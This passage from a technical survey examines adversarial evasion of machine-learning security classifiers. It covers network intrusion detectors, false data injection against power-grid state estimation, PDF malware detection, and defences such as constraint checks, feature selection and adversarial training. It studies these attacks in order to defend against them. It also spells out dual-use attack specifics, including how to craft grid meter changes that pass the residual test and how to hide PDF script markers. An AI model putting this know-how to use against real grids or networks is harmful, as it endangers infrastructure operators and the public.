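The theory that Sheatsley and colleagues learned from the NSL-KDD training data rejected 1.7% of genuine test records. At that rate, the check would flag about 17,000 flows a day on a network that carries a million, and those connections would fail if the system blocks flagged flows.

If the flagged flows go to an analyst, most of the analyst's work is wasted. Suppose that 100 of the million flows are adversarial and that the check catches 82 of them, assuming the 82% violation rate from 2021 holds. The analyst then has about 17,082 flags to review, of which one in 208 is adversarial. The check would probably catch fewer flows from an attacker who has to send packets, because the 82% rate comes from an attack that edited feature vectors.

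The classifier also raises false alarms. Zaro set each detector's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million benign flows. Adding a learned check with the NSL-KDD rejection rate could raise the total to as many as 27,000.

The rejection rate on a working network is hard to predict from the 1.7%, because more than half of the NSL-KDD test records are attacks and the paper doesn't report how many of the 401 rejected records were benign. Flagging an ordinary attack does the operator no harm and may help. If most of the rejected records were attacks, benign users would be affected much less than the overall rate suggests.

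Exact rules flag far fewer genuine records. In Espindola and colleagues' test, all 4,937 unaltered records passed. If the records were independent, that result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.06%, or 600 flags per million, which is far below 17,000. Extraction guarantees that any flow computed from real packets satisfies these rules, so they never reject a genuine flow, but they also never reject an attack made of real packets. To catch more attacks, the operator has to add learned rules, which reject some genuine traffic.

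### Violations as an alarm

Sheatsley and colleagues also propose using the check more gently, to flag flows that deserve attention. They suggest that a rising violation rate could alert the operator to *drift*, a change in the traffic that makes the learned rules outdated.

The rejection rate is much more informative than a single flag. In a batch of 10,000 flows, a 1.7% rejection rate gives 170 violations on average, with a standard deviation of about 13 if the flows are independent. A rise to 300 would clearly indicate a change, but the 20 extra violations from an intruder who sends 20 infeasible records could easily be chance. Monitoring the rate can therefore reveal a new application or a faulty exporter, but rarely a single careful attacker.

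Traffic can drift quickly. Zaro set the detectors' thresholds on the earlier part of a five-day capture and tested three of them on the later part. Their false-alarm rates rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. These are classifier thresholds, not learned clauses, but both depend on past traffic, so a learned check's false-alarm rate would probably rise in a similar way.

Sheatsley and colleagues suggest keeping the theory current by deleting any clause that a new observation contradicts, which takes one pass through the clauses. Restoring a clause is harder because several old records may have contradicted it, so they suggest keeping a list of the clauses deleted because of each record. When an operator decides a record is outdated, the program can restore the clauses that no other record contradicts.

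Attackers can also exploit automatic updates. If the system treats flagged flows as new evidence about the domain, an attacker can submit one infeasible record and make the program delete the clauses that would have caught the next. To prevent this, someone has to confirm that a flagged flow is genuine before it changes the rules, so the analyst again has 17,000 flags to review.

### The residual test in a power grid

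Power companies have long checked their meter readings for consistency, and one can prove which false readings this check misses. A control centre estimates the grid's state from the readings of meters across the grid. There are more meters than unknowns, so the readings have to agree with one another.

In the simplified linear model that engineers call the DC model, the readings *z* depend on the unknowns *x* through a matrix *H*, plus small meter errors *e*:

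$$z = Hx + e.$$

The control centre finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings. It then computes the *residual*, z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and the ones the estimate implies. If the size of the residual exceeds a threshold τ, at least one reading is probably bad. The operator sets τ from the expected meter errors to get a chosen false-alarm rate.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can get around this test. The attacker picks any error *c* to introduce into the estimate and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. Because the estimate depends linearly on the readings, it moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

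$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

This is the old residual, so if the original readings pass, the false ones pass too.

Take a substation that feeds two lines. One meter measures the power on line A, one measures line B, and a third measures the total. The two unknowns are the true flows on the lines, and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a simplification, since the unknowns in a real grid are usually voltage angles. It has the same form as the rule that a round-trip time is the sum of two handshake delays. Suppose the three meters are equally accurate and the threshold is 0.5.

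| Readings | A | B | Total | Estimate for A and B | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 30.1 | 19.9 | 50.3 | 30.2 and 20.0 | 0.17 |
| Only A raised by 5 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 50.3 | 33.5 and 18.3 | 2.71 |
| A and total raised by 5 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 55.3 | 35.2 and 20.0 | 0.17 |
| A raised by 5, B lowered by 5 | 35.1 | 14.9 | 50.3 | 35.2 and 15.0 | 0.17 |

The test catches the change to one meter but misses both coordinated changes. It would also miss them if the shift were 500 instead of 5, because the test restricts the direction of a change, not its size.

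Without the test, an attacker could change the readings of the three meters in three independent ways. The test leaves two, one for each unknown. If all three meters measured the same line, there would be only one unknown, and the attacker would have to shift all three readings by the same amount. In general, with *m* meters and *n* unknowns, the test reduces the attacker's choices from *m* dimensions to *n*.

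The check has to tolerate measurement noise, so an attack can pass without satisfying the constraints exactly. In the example, someone who controls only meter A can raise its reading by 1.1. The residual grows to 0.46, which is still under the threshold, and the estimate for line A rises by about 0.7. The journal version of the paper (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) calls such changes *generalised* false data injection attacks. They work even where the attacker controls too few meters for an exact attack.

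### Which meters the attacker needs

An attacker can change only the meters they control, so *Hc* must be zero for all the others. In the substation example, the attacker needs two meters, and any two will do. Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls any set of more than *m* − *n* meters can always find an undetected change.

The attack was tested in simulations of standard grids, the largest of which had 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and consumers connect) and 1,122 meters. If that grid has 299 unknowns, one fewer than its buses, as in the nine-bus grid, the proof guarantees an attack only for someone who controls at least 824 meters. In the simulations, far fewer were usually enough. An attacker who controlled a random 30% of the meters could find an undetected change about 60% of the time, and one who controlled more than 40% could almost always find one.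 In a 118-bus grid, an attacker with 30% of the meters succeeded only about 10% of the time.

An attacker who can choose which meters to take over needs very few. Liu and colleagues report that controlling ten of the 1,122 meters was usually enough to put a specific error into one chosen unknown. When any wrong estimate would do, their search found an attack on four meters in about 110 milliseconds on an ordinary PC. Few meters are enough because each meter in a real grid depends on only a few nearby unknowns, so a local change affects few readings.

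The attacker also has to know *H*, which depends on how the grid is connected. Liu and colleagues point out that maintenance and failures often change the connections, and that normally only the control centre has this information. Many of the meters are in guarded substations, and an experienced operator might notice a strange estimate even if the residual looks normal. These obstacles provide protection that the consistency rules alone do not.

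Protecting some of the meters adds another such limit. If the meter for the total is secure, the attacker in the example can still raise A and lower B. If the meter for line A is also secure, neither unknown can change without altering a protected reading, so no undetected attack is possible. To rule out every undetected attack, the protected readings must determine all the unknowns by themselves, which takes at least *n* meters. An operator who cares about only some of the unknowns may need fewer. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) presents methods for finding the cheapest set of meters that protects a chosen group of unknowns.

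A value that the defender measures independently also limits what an attacker can falsify in a submitted flow record. For example, the round-trip time must equal the sum of the two handshake delays. If the defender's own monitor has timed both delays, the attacker can't falsify any of the three values. But an attacker who supplies all three can choose any two freely and set the third to match.

*Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) describes the same blind spot in the more accurate AC model, in which a non-linear function *h* replaces the matrix. According to the paper, the attacker replaces the readings *z* with *h*(*x* + *c*), the readings that a grid in the false state would give. The resulting estimate moves demand between places within one part of the grid but keeps the total the same.

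### Detectors for altered timing

Even when every altered input satisfies the rules, a defender can look for statistical traces of the attack. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tried this on traffic from household devices such as cameras and smart speakers. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. One trained only on benign traffic reconstructs attacks badly, and a large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

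The validity check was meant to catch PANDA, an attack that turns 235 packets into a black-and-white image. Each row encodes one packet in 235 bits, and the first 32 bits hold the time since the previous packet. PANDA changes only those 32 columns, in the direction that makes the autoencoder's error look benign.

One of the two new detectors measures how much of the reconstruction error falls in the timing columns, and flags the image if the share is at least 0.16. If the error were spread evenly, the share would be about 0.14 (32 ÷ 235). For cameras, it averaged about 0.04 in clean images and 0.32 in altered ones. The other detector trains a small autoencoder on the timing bits alone and flags the image if the error is large.

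| | Error-location detector | Timing detector |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Altered images in memory | Images saved as packets and read back |
| Altered windows flagged | 38,947 of 39,058 (99.7%) | 1,323 of 1,342 (98.6%) |
| Clean windows flagged | 2 of 39,058 | 1 of 1,342 |

These false-alarm rates are far below 1.7%, although one false alarm in 1,342 windows is too few for a reliable estimate. The averages also hide weak results for one smart bulb, where the error-location detector caught only 28% of the altered port scans and 24% of the altered service scans. The detector missed only 111 windows in total, so there can't have been many windows of these scans.

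A more serious problem is that converting the altered images to packets undoes much of the attack before the timing detector examines them. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the images as packets, the times had to be whole microseconds and each timestamp had to come after the one before. When they read the packets back, the original autoencoder's error had returned almost to its level for the unaltered malicious traffic.

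The error-location detector's 99.7% comes from images in memory. The attack's formula moves timing bits by 0.5, so a bit in these images can end up halfway between 0 and 1, which is impossible in a packet. A rule that every bit must be 0 or 1 would catch any such image without a second detector. The timing detector's 98.6% comes from packets written to a file, but the original autoencoder would probably have caught many of those again by itself.

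Both detectors examine timing because PANDA changes only timing, and Bunzel and Siwakoti assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detectors. An attacker who also changed packet lengths or ports could spread the error over more columns and bring the timing share back below 0.16. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that such an attacker might evade both detectors and leave testing this to future work.

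## Building constraints into features and training

A run-time check can't reject an attack made of real packets, but a defender can also use the rules while designing and training the classifier. The defender can add features that an attacker must keep consistent, drop the features that are easiest to alter, or train on adversarial examples that obey the rules.

### Extra features that the attacker must keep consistent

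Simonetto and colleagues suspected that extra constraints would make a classifier harder to attack, so they built new features out of existing ones. Each new feature depends on two others. It equals 1 if exactly one of the two is at or above its average in the training data, and 0 otherwise. With $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_2$ for the averages and ⊕ for exclusive-or ("one or the other, but not both"), the new feature is

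$$f_e(x) = (\bar f_1 \le x_1) \oplus (\bar f_2 \le x_2).$$

A new rule requires the feature to match this definition after an attack as well.

The invented flow record has a mean packet size of 600 bytes and lasts two seconds. Suppose the training averages are 500 bytes and three seconds.

| Change to the flow | Mean size at least 500? | Duration at least 3 s? | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | 1 |
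| Stretch it to 2.5 s | Yes | No | 1 |
| Stretch it to 3.5 s | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Stretch it to 3.5 s and cut the mean to 450 bytes | No | Yes | 1 |

An attack that stretches the flow to 3.5 seconds must also switch the new feature from 1 to 0, or the record will be infeasible.

Simonetto and colleagues chose exclusive-or because it isn't differentiable, which makes the rule hard for a gradient attack to satisfy. They paired only the most important mutable features and kept the number of pairs below a quarter of the number of original features. The loan data gained ten new features built from five original ones, and the botnet data gained 171 built from 19. The attacker knows the new features and their rules. With these features added, the models classified clean data about as well as before.

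The table gives the success rate of MoEvA2, the genetic search that accounts for the rules.

| Model | Original features | With added constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 97.48% | 80.43% |
| Botnet, neural network | 100% | 0% |
| Loans, random forest | 41.51% | 19.73% |
| Botnet, random forest | 5.41% | 6.63% |
| Windows programs, random forest | 39.30% | 28.52% |
| Web addresses, random forest | 31.89% | 20.99% |

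The success rate of C-PGD, the gradient attack with penalties, fell from 9.85% of loans to zero. The rise for the botnet forest is about five records out of 389, so it may be due to chance.

### Where the gain could come from

Adding a feature computed from other features doesn't limit which loan applications or network flows an attacker can submit, because the defender's software fills in the new feature correctly for each one. Any gain in robustness must therefore come from a changed model, a harder search for adversarial examples, or the way the experiment measures success.

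Training with extra features moves the model's decision boundary. The new boundary may lie further from the attacked records, but nothing guarantees this.

The search also becomes harder. On loans, MoEvA2 reached 84% success after 12 generations against the original network, but needed 100 generations against the defended ones. MoEvA2 alters features at random, so when a longer duration changes the correct value of a new feature, another random change has to set the feature to that value. With 171 new features, most candidates will break some rule.

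The distance limit may explain even more of the gain. An attack on the loan data can move a record by at most 0.2 in straight-line distance, and switching a 0/1 feature is a move of 1. If the limit covers the new features, the attack can't switch any of them, so it can't usefully move any of the five important features across its average. On the botnet data the limit is 4. Moving one of the nineteen important features across its average switches all 18 new features that depend on it, a distance of √18, or about 4.24. Moving several across switches at least 18, unless all nineteen cross at once. The fall from 100% to 0% on the botnet network could therefore come from the limit alone, which a real attacker doesn't have to obey.

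C-PGD would have the same problem. Its repair function could recompute the new features, but C-PGD then clips the record back inside the distance limit. On loans, if the repair had switched a feature from 0 to 1, clipping would reduce it to 0.2 at most, which breaks the rule again. Its successor CAPGD, as Djilani and colleagues describe it, repairs the record after clipping, so its records would satisfy the rule but might lie outside the limit.

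An attacker can avoid the harder search by searching over only the original features and computing the new ones from them before each query. MoEvA2 needs only the model's output, so it could treat the defended detector as an ordinary classifier on the original features. Nobody seems to have published a test of this attack on the exclusive-or features, so it is unknown whether it would undo the defence. Only the protection that comes from the changed boundary would be sure to remain.

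### Scoring features by how easily an attacker can alter them

Instead of adding features, a defender can remove the ones that an attacker controls. Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy propose a way to choose them in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*. Their score runs from 0, for a feature that an attacker can't usefully alter, to 1. It combines five criteria:

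| Criterion | Value |
|---|---|
| Function | 0 for protocols, addresses, port numbers, services and connection states; otherwise 1 |
| Possible values | 0.5 for a feature with two values, rising to 1 for one with 255 or more |
| Correlation | 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2ᶜ, where *c* is the number of strongly correlated features |
| Access | For return traffic and statistics across several flows: 1 if the feature closely follows one outgoing feature, 0.5 if it depends on several, 0 if on none; for all other features, 1 |
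| Whole flow | 0.5 for means, standard deviations and similar features; otherwise 1 |

The score is the fifth root of the product of the five values, so a single zero makes the score zero. A score of 0 is low, a score of at least 0.87 is high, and anything between is medium. The upper cut-off is roughly the fifth root of 0.5, so a feature with one value of 0.5 and four of 1 still scores high.

Suppose the duration and the mean size of outgoing packets each have two strongly correlated features and many possible values. The correlation value is 0.625 for both. Duration scores the fifth root of 0.625, or 0.91, which is high. The mean size of outgoing packets also gets a factor of 0.5 because it depends on the whole flow, so it scores the fifth root of 0.3125, or 0.79, which is medium. The mean size of returned packets scores 0 if it doesn't correlate with anything the attacker sends.

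Of the 47 features in UNSW-NB15, 25 scored low, four medium and 18 high. In a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a larger flow dataset, 38 scored low, 19 medium and 31 high. elShehaby and Matrawy removed identifiers and timestamps, then trained four kinds of detector on the low-scoring features alone. F1 scores fell by at most 0.003 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.0002 on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

Dropping about half the features reduces accuracy surprisingly little. On UNSW-NB15, three of the four detectors reached exactly the same accuracy, 98.79%, with only the low-scoring features, and the support vector machine had already reached it with all the features. A few of the remaining features may nearly determine the label in this dataset. If that results from how the dataset was made, the same selection could reduce accuracy much more on a working network.

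### What the score was tested against

The defence has two other versions for operators who want to keep the model's structure. Both replace each easily altered feature with a fixed neutral value, such as its average. Accuracy holds up if the operator also does this during training, but it can fall sharply if the operator does it only when the detector is running, because the model may depend on a feature that no longer varies. On a set of malware traffic, the run-time-only version cut a support vector machine's F1 score from 0.985 to 0.442, and the model caught only 31% of malicious flows. Adjusting the decision threshold and other settings brought the F1 score for malicious traffic back up to 0.82.

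elShehaby and Matrawy then tested an attack that adds random bytes to packets without knowing anything about the detector. They padded TCP and UDP packets against four detectors, which makes eight combinations. Before the defence, the attack had some success in three of them: 22.5% and 39.4% against the support vector machine and 38.4% against a convolutional network. The other five were at 0% from the start. With any version of the defence, all eight were at 0%.

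They also ran Alhussien and colleagues' constrained attacks on UNSW-NB15. ZOO's success rate fell from 19.79% to 0%, and C&W's fell from 59.70% to 0%. Adversarial training reduced these rates to 0.81% and 3.89%, but generating its 12,666 examples took at least 40 minutes for each attack.

The zeros are weaker evidence for the defence than they appear. Padding changes packet sizes and byte counts, so it can't change the output of a detector that no longer uses any feature that depends on them. A vector attack also can't change the output if it alters only features the defender has replaced with constants. These tests confirm that the defence removed the features those attacks use. None of them involved an attacker who knew which features remained and tried to change those.

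Such an attacker may have more options than the score suggests. The function criterion gives a port number a zero, but a client can usually choose its source port without affecting the attack. An attacker can also change the size of a web server's reply by sending a different request, and slowing down a scan changes how many of the network's last 100 connections went to the same target. These changes are close to what Verkerken and colleagues mean by altering the attacker's commands instead of the packets.

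Selecting features by function is still better than removing them at random, as elShehaby and Matrawy argue in response to Sheatsley and colleagues' result with five random features. They aim to leave the attacker few easily altered features, however many the detector uses.

### Features that a working attack can't lose

In earlier work on malicious PDF files, *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a *conserved feature* as one that an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the attack. For example, if a PDF runs a malicious script when someone opens it, the attacker has to keep the part of the file that launches the script but can remove labels that only state an object's type.

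Statistical feature selection doesn't find conserved features, because it looks for differences between malicious and harmless files. Whether a PDF names an author can be a good clue, since lazy attackers leave the field blank, but an attacker can easily fill it in. A conserved feature may be a poor clue, because harmless files can contain it too.

Tong and colleagues first measured how well ordinary adversarial training works without this knowledge. They repeatedly attacked the classifier, added the successful examples to the training data and retrained it. In one version, the attack could change feature vectors in any way, with a larger penalty for larger changes. The other version used EvadeML, a genetic search that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of real PDF files and runs each result in an isolated system to check that it is still malicious.

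They then attacked every classifier with EvadeML, starting from 100 malicious files not used in training. The table gives the share of files for which the attack failed.

| Detector | Features | No defence | Trained on altered vectors | Trained on EvadeML's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | File structure | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | File structure | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | File content | 2% | 100% | 96% |
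| PDFRate, yes/no | File content | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Training on altered vectors was enough for the detectors that use file content but left a large gap for the two that use structure. Tong and colleagues report that the gap shrinks substantially when the attack used in training cannot change the conserved features. Unlike elShehaby and Matrawy, they keep the easily altered features in the model and let the training attack change them, so the classifier can learn how much weight to give them.

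A classifier trained on EvadeML's files was vulnerable to several other attacks on real files, while one trained on altered feature vectors with the conserved features fixed withstood them. Training on one realistic attack may therefore protect well against that attack but give little protection against others.

A conserved feature can still disappear from the feature vector if the extraction software misses it. In a PDF, a name such as /JS, which marks a script, can also be written in character codes as /#4a#53. The script still runs, but a program that searches for the text /JS misses the name. Tong and colleagues found that classifiers trained on altered feature vectors withstood even attacks that hide conserved features this way.

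### Training on feasible examples

Adversarial training usually follows a formula from Mądry and colleagues. With θ for the model's parameters, *L* for its loss and *S* for the permitted changes, it looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part finds the change that raises the current model's loss the most, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce that loss on average. To train on feasible examples, the defender limits *S* to changes that satisfy the domain constraints.

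Simonetto and colleagues used a simpler procedure called *adversarial retraining*. They attacked the finished model, added the feasible examples to its training data with their correct labels, and trained it again. They then tested it with an attack that could move records four times as far as the one that produced the training examples.

On loan data, retraining on MoEvA2's examples cut that attack's success rate from 97.48% to 85.20%. Retraining on the same number of C-PGD examples, made from the same original loans, cut it only to 94.90%. Both sets satisfied the constraints, so feasibility alone doesn't determine how useful an example is for training. A stronger search probably finds examples that expose more of the model's mistakes.

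Retraining cut the attack's success rate against the botnet detector from 100% to 0.8%, or about three records in 389. The difference from the loan results may come from the data. The botnet detector separates botnet traffic from normal traffic almost perfectly, so it has room to move its decision boundary away from the attacked records. The loan model misclassifies many applicants even without an attack.

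The next table shows MoEvA2's success rate when the researchers combined retraining with the exclusive-or features. The loan network's retraining figure is lower here because the researchers retrained on all the examples MoEvA2 found.

| Model | No defence | Retraining | Added constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 97.48% | 82.00% | 80.43% | 77.43% |
| Loans, random forest | 41.51% | 3.90% | 19.73% | 0.77% |
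| Botnet, random forest | 5.41% | 4.67% | 6.63% | 4.67% |
| Windows programs, random forest | 39.30% | 37.69% | 28.52% | 28.98% |
| Web addresses, random forest | 31.89% | 22.14% | 20.99% | 15.94% |

Compared with the better single defence, combining the defences lowered the success rate by three to five percentage points on three models and made no real difference on the other two. The doubts about the distance limit also apply to the last two columns.

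Retraining has a different weakness in that these models were tested with the same attack that supplied their training examples. The fragility of the PDF classifiers suggests that the 0.8% result on botnet traffic may not hold against another kind of attack.

### Whether cheap, impossible examples are good enough

Feasible examples take longer to generate than impossible ones, and real attack objects take longer still. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on Windows malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while AIMED, an attack that edits the actual program and checks that it still works, took 45.3 seconds. If training on PGD's examples also protected against AIMED, defenders could avoid most of that time.

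They tested the idea on three tasks. For text, the low-compute attack changed letters ("pKorly executed comedy"), while the realistic one, TextFooler, swapped in words of similar meaning ("faintly executed comedy"). For botnet traffic, the low-compute attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE, which recomputes dependent features by formula. For malware, they compared PGD and MoEvA2 with AIMED.

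The table gives *robust accuracy* under the realistic attack. This is the share of attacked inputs that the model still labels correctly. For malware, the column for examples that take little compute to generate gives results for training on PGD examples.

| Task | No defence | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
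| News topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples, which take less computation to generate, worked as well as training on realistic ones for botnet traffic, but helped only a little for text and did almost nothing for malware. Generating four times as many unrealistic examples didn't improve the results for text or malware. For botnets, training on unrealistic examples from PGD also lowered the model's performance on clean data less than training on realistic ones from FENCE.

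Whether examples satisfied the constraints didn't predict whether training on them would help. Training on PGD's botnet examples gave complete protection, even though none of them satisfied the constraints. MoEvA2's malware examples all did, yet robust accuracy after training on them was 75.75%, slightly below the undefended model's. The malware constraints cover properties such as the declared number of imported functions, and a vector can satisfy all of them without corresponding to any working program.

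In the botnet experiment, FENCE altered feature vectors, but nobody sent the resulting traffic. The experiment therefore shows that infeasible vectors can protect against feasible ones, but it doesn't test protection against real packets. In the malware test, where the realistic attack did produce working files, training on unrealistic examples failed to protect the detector. The PDF results are more encouraging, since training on altered vectors fully protected the content-based detectors against real files.

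Catillo and colleagues worry about training detectors on unrealistic vectors. The botnet and PDF results show that such training can work, but a defender has to test the trained detector against a realistic attack before relying on it. The test needs only a small batch of unrealistic examples, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found that where a small batch brought no benefit, a larger one didn't either.

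### Direction, distance and the features that change

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain their results by comparing where the attacks move an input. The first measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two attacks move an input in the same direction and 0 if the directions are at right angles. The second, *aggressiveness*, is the distance an attack moves an input divided by the distance from that input to the nearest genuine example of the class the attacker wants:

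$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})}.$$

Here *x̂* is the altered input, *D* is straight-line distance, and *xⁿⁿ* is the nearest genuine example that the model correctly assigns to that class.

| Task | Similarity of direction | Aggressiveness, cheap attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
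| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware attacks move inputs in very different directions and over very different distances, which fits the failure of cheap training there. (The average of 42.26 may be due to a few extreme files. The paper lists a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02, and zero for AIMED, so the two were probably swapped.)

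The measures don't explain why botnet training worked better than text training, because the directions are about equally similar in both cases and the distances match more closely for text. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the letter-changing attack's examples were less spread out than TextFooler's, so they left part of the vulnerable region uncovered.

For botnets, the features that change explain the result better. PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. If a detector's weakness lies mostly in one feature, training on any attack that exploits that feature can make the model rely on it less. For malware, MoEvA2 altered only statistics about how often each byte value occurs, while AIMED also changed many features that describe imported functions. Training on MoEvA2's examples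 couldn't correct mistakes involving features that MoEvA2 never altered.

This may also explain why fixing the conserved features helped in the PDF study. Fixing them steers the training attack towards features that a real attacker would change, whereas an attack that follows consistency rules can still alter the wrong features. The two studies used different file types and classifiers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

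### Changing the context of a foundation model

Tabular foundation models allow a newer form of adversarial training, in which the defender changes the context (the labelled rows given to the model with each new row) instead of the model itself. Djilani and colleagues call this *adversarial in-context learning*.

1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Attack the rows in one part while the model uses the other four as context.
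3. Put the altered rows back into the context with their original, correct labels.
4. Do the same for each of the other parts, then divide the context again and repeat for up to 20 rounds.

Each attack starts from the clean version of a row, so the changes don't accumulate. The context gradually fills with altered rows with their correct labels, and the model can compare a new adversarial row with them.

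The researchers compared this with *fine-tuning*, which updates the model's parameters on adversarial examples and leaves the context clean. They used CAA, the combined gradient and genetic attack, for both training and testing, but allowed it to change records more in testing. The table shows robust accuracy on the class under attack.

| Model and data | No defence | Fine-tuning | Adversarial context |
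|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% |
| TabPFNv2, web addresses | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, loans | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% |
| TabICL, web addresses | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% |
| TabICL, intensive care | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% |

Changing the context worked much better than fine-tuning in every case and took a similar amount of time. Djilani and colleagues suggest that these models depend more on their context than on their parameters when they face a new task. Accuracy on clean data fell only slightly, for example from 96.4% to 95.3% for TabPFNv2 on web addresses.

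The choice of training attack matters here too. Filling TabPFNv2's context with examples from CAPGD alone gave it a robust accuracy on web addresses of 94.7% against CAPGD but only 25.9% against CAA, about the same as with no defence.

Some conventional models did better after ordinary adversarial training. RLN, a neural network that CAA had fooled on every loan, reached 63.0% robust accuracy on loans, and another network, TabTransformer, reached 69.9%. But the method is unreliable. The robust accuracy of STG, the most robust model on loans before adversarial training, fell from 52.6% to 13.4%, and its accuracy on unaltered loans in the same class fell from 66.0% to 16.7%. TabNet stopped recognising that class of loans.

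These scores cover only the class under attack, so a model can raise its score by assigning more rows to that class. This doesn't seem to explain much of the gain from an adversarial context. On the intensive-care data, the share of TabICL's positive predictions that were correct fell only from 32.2% to 29.4%, while its robust accuracy rose by 24 percentage points. The defence has not been tested on network flows.
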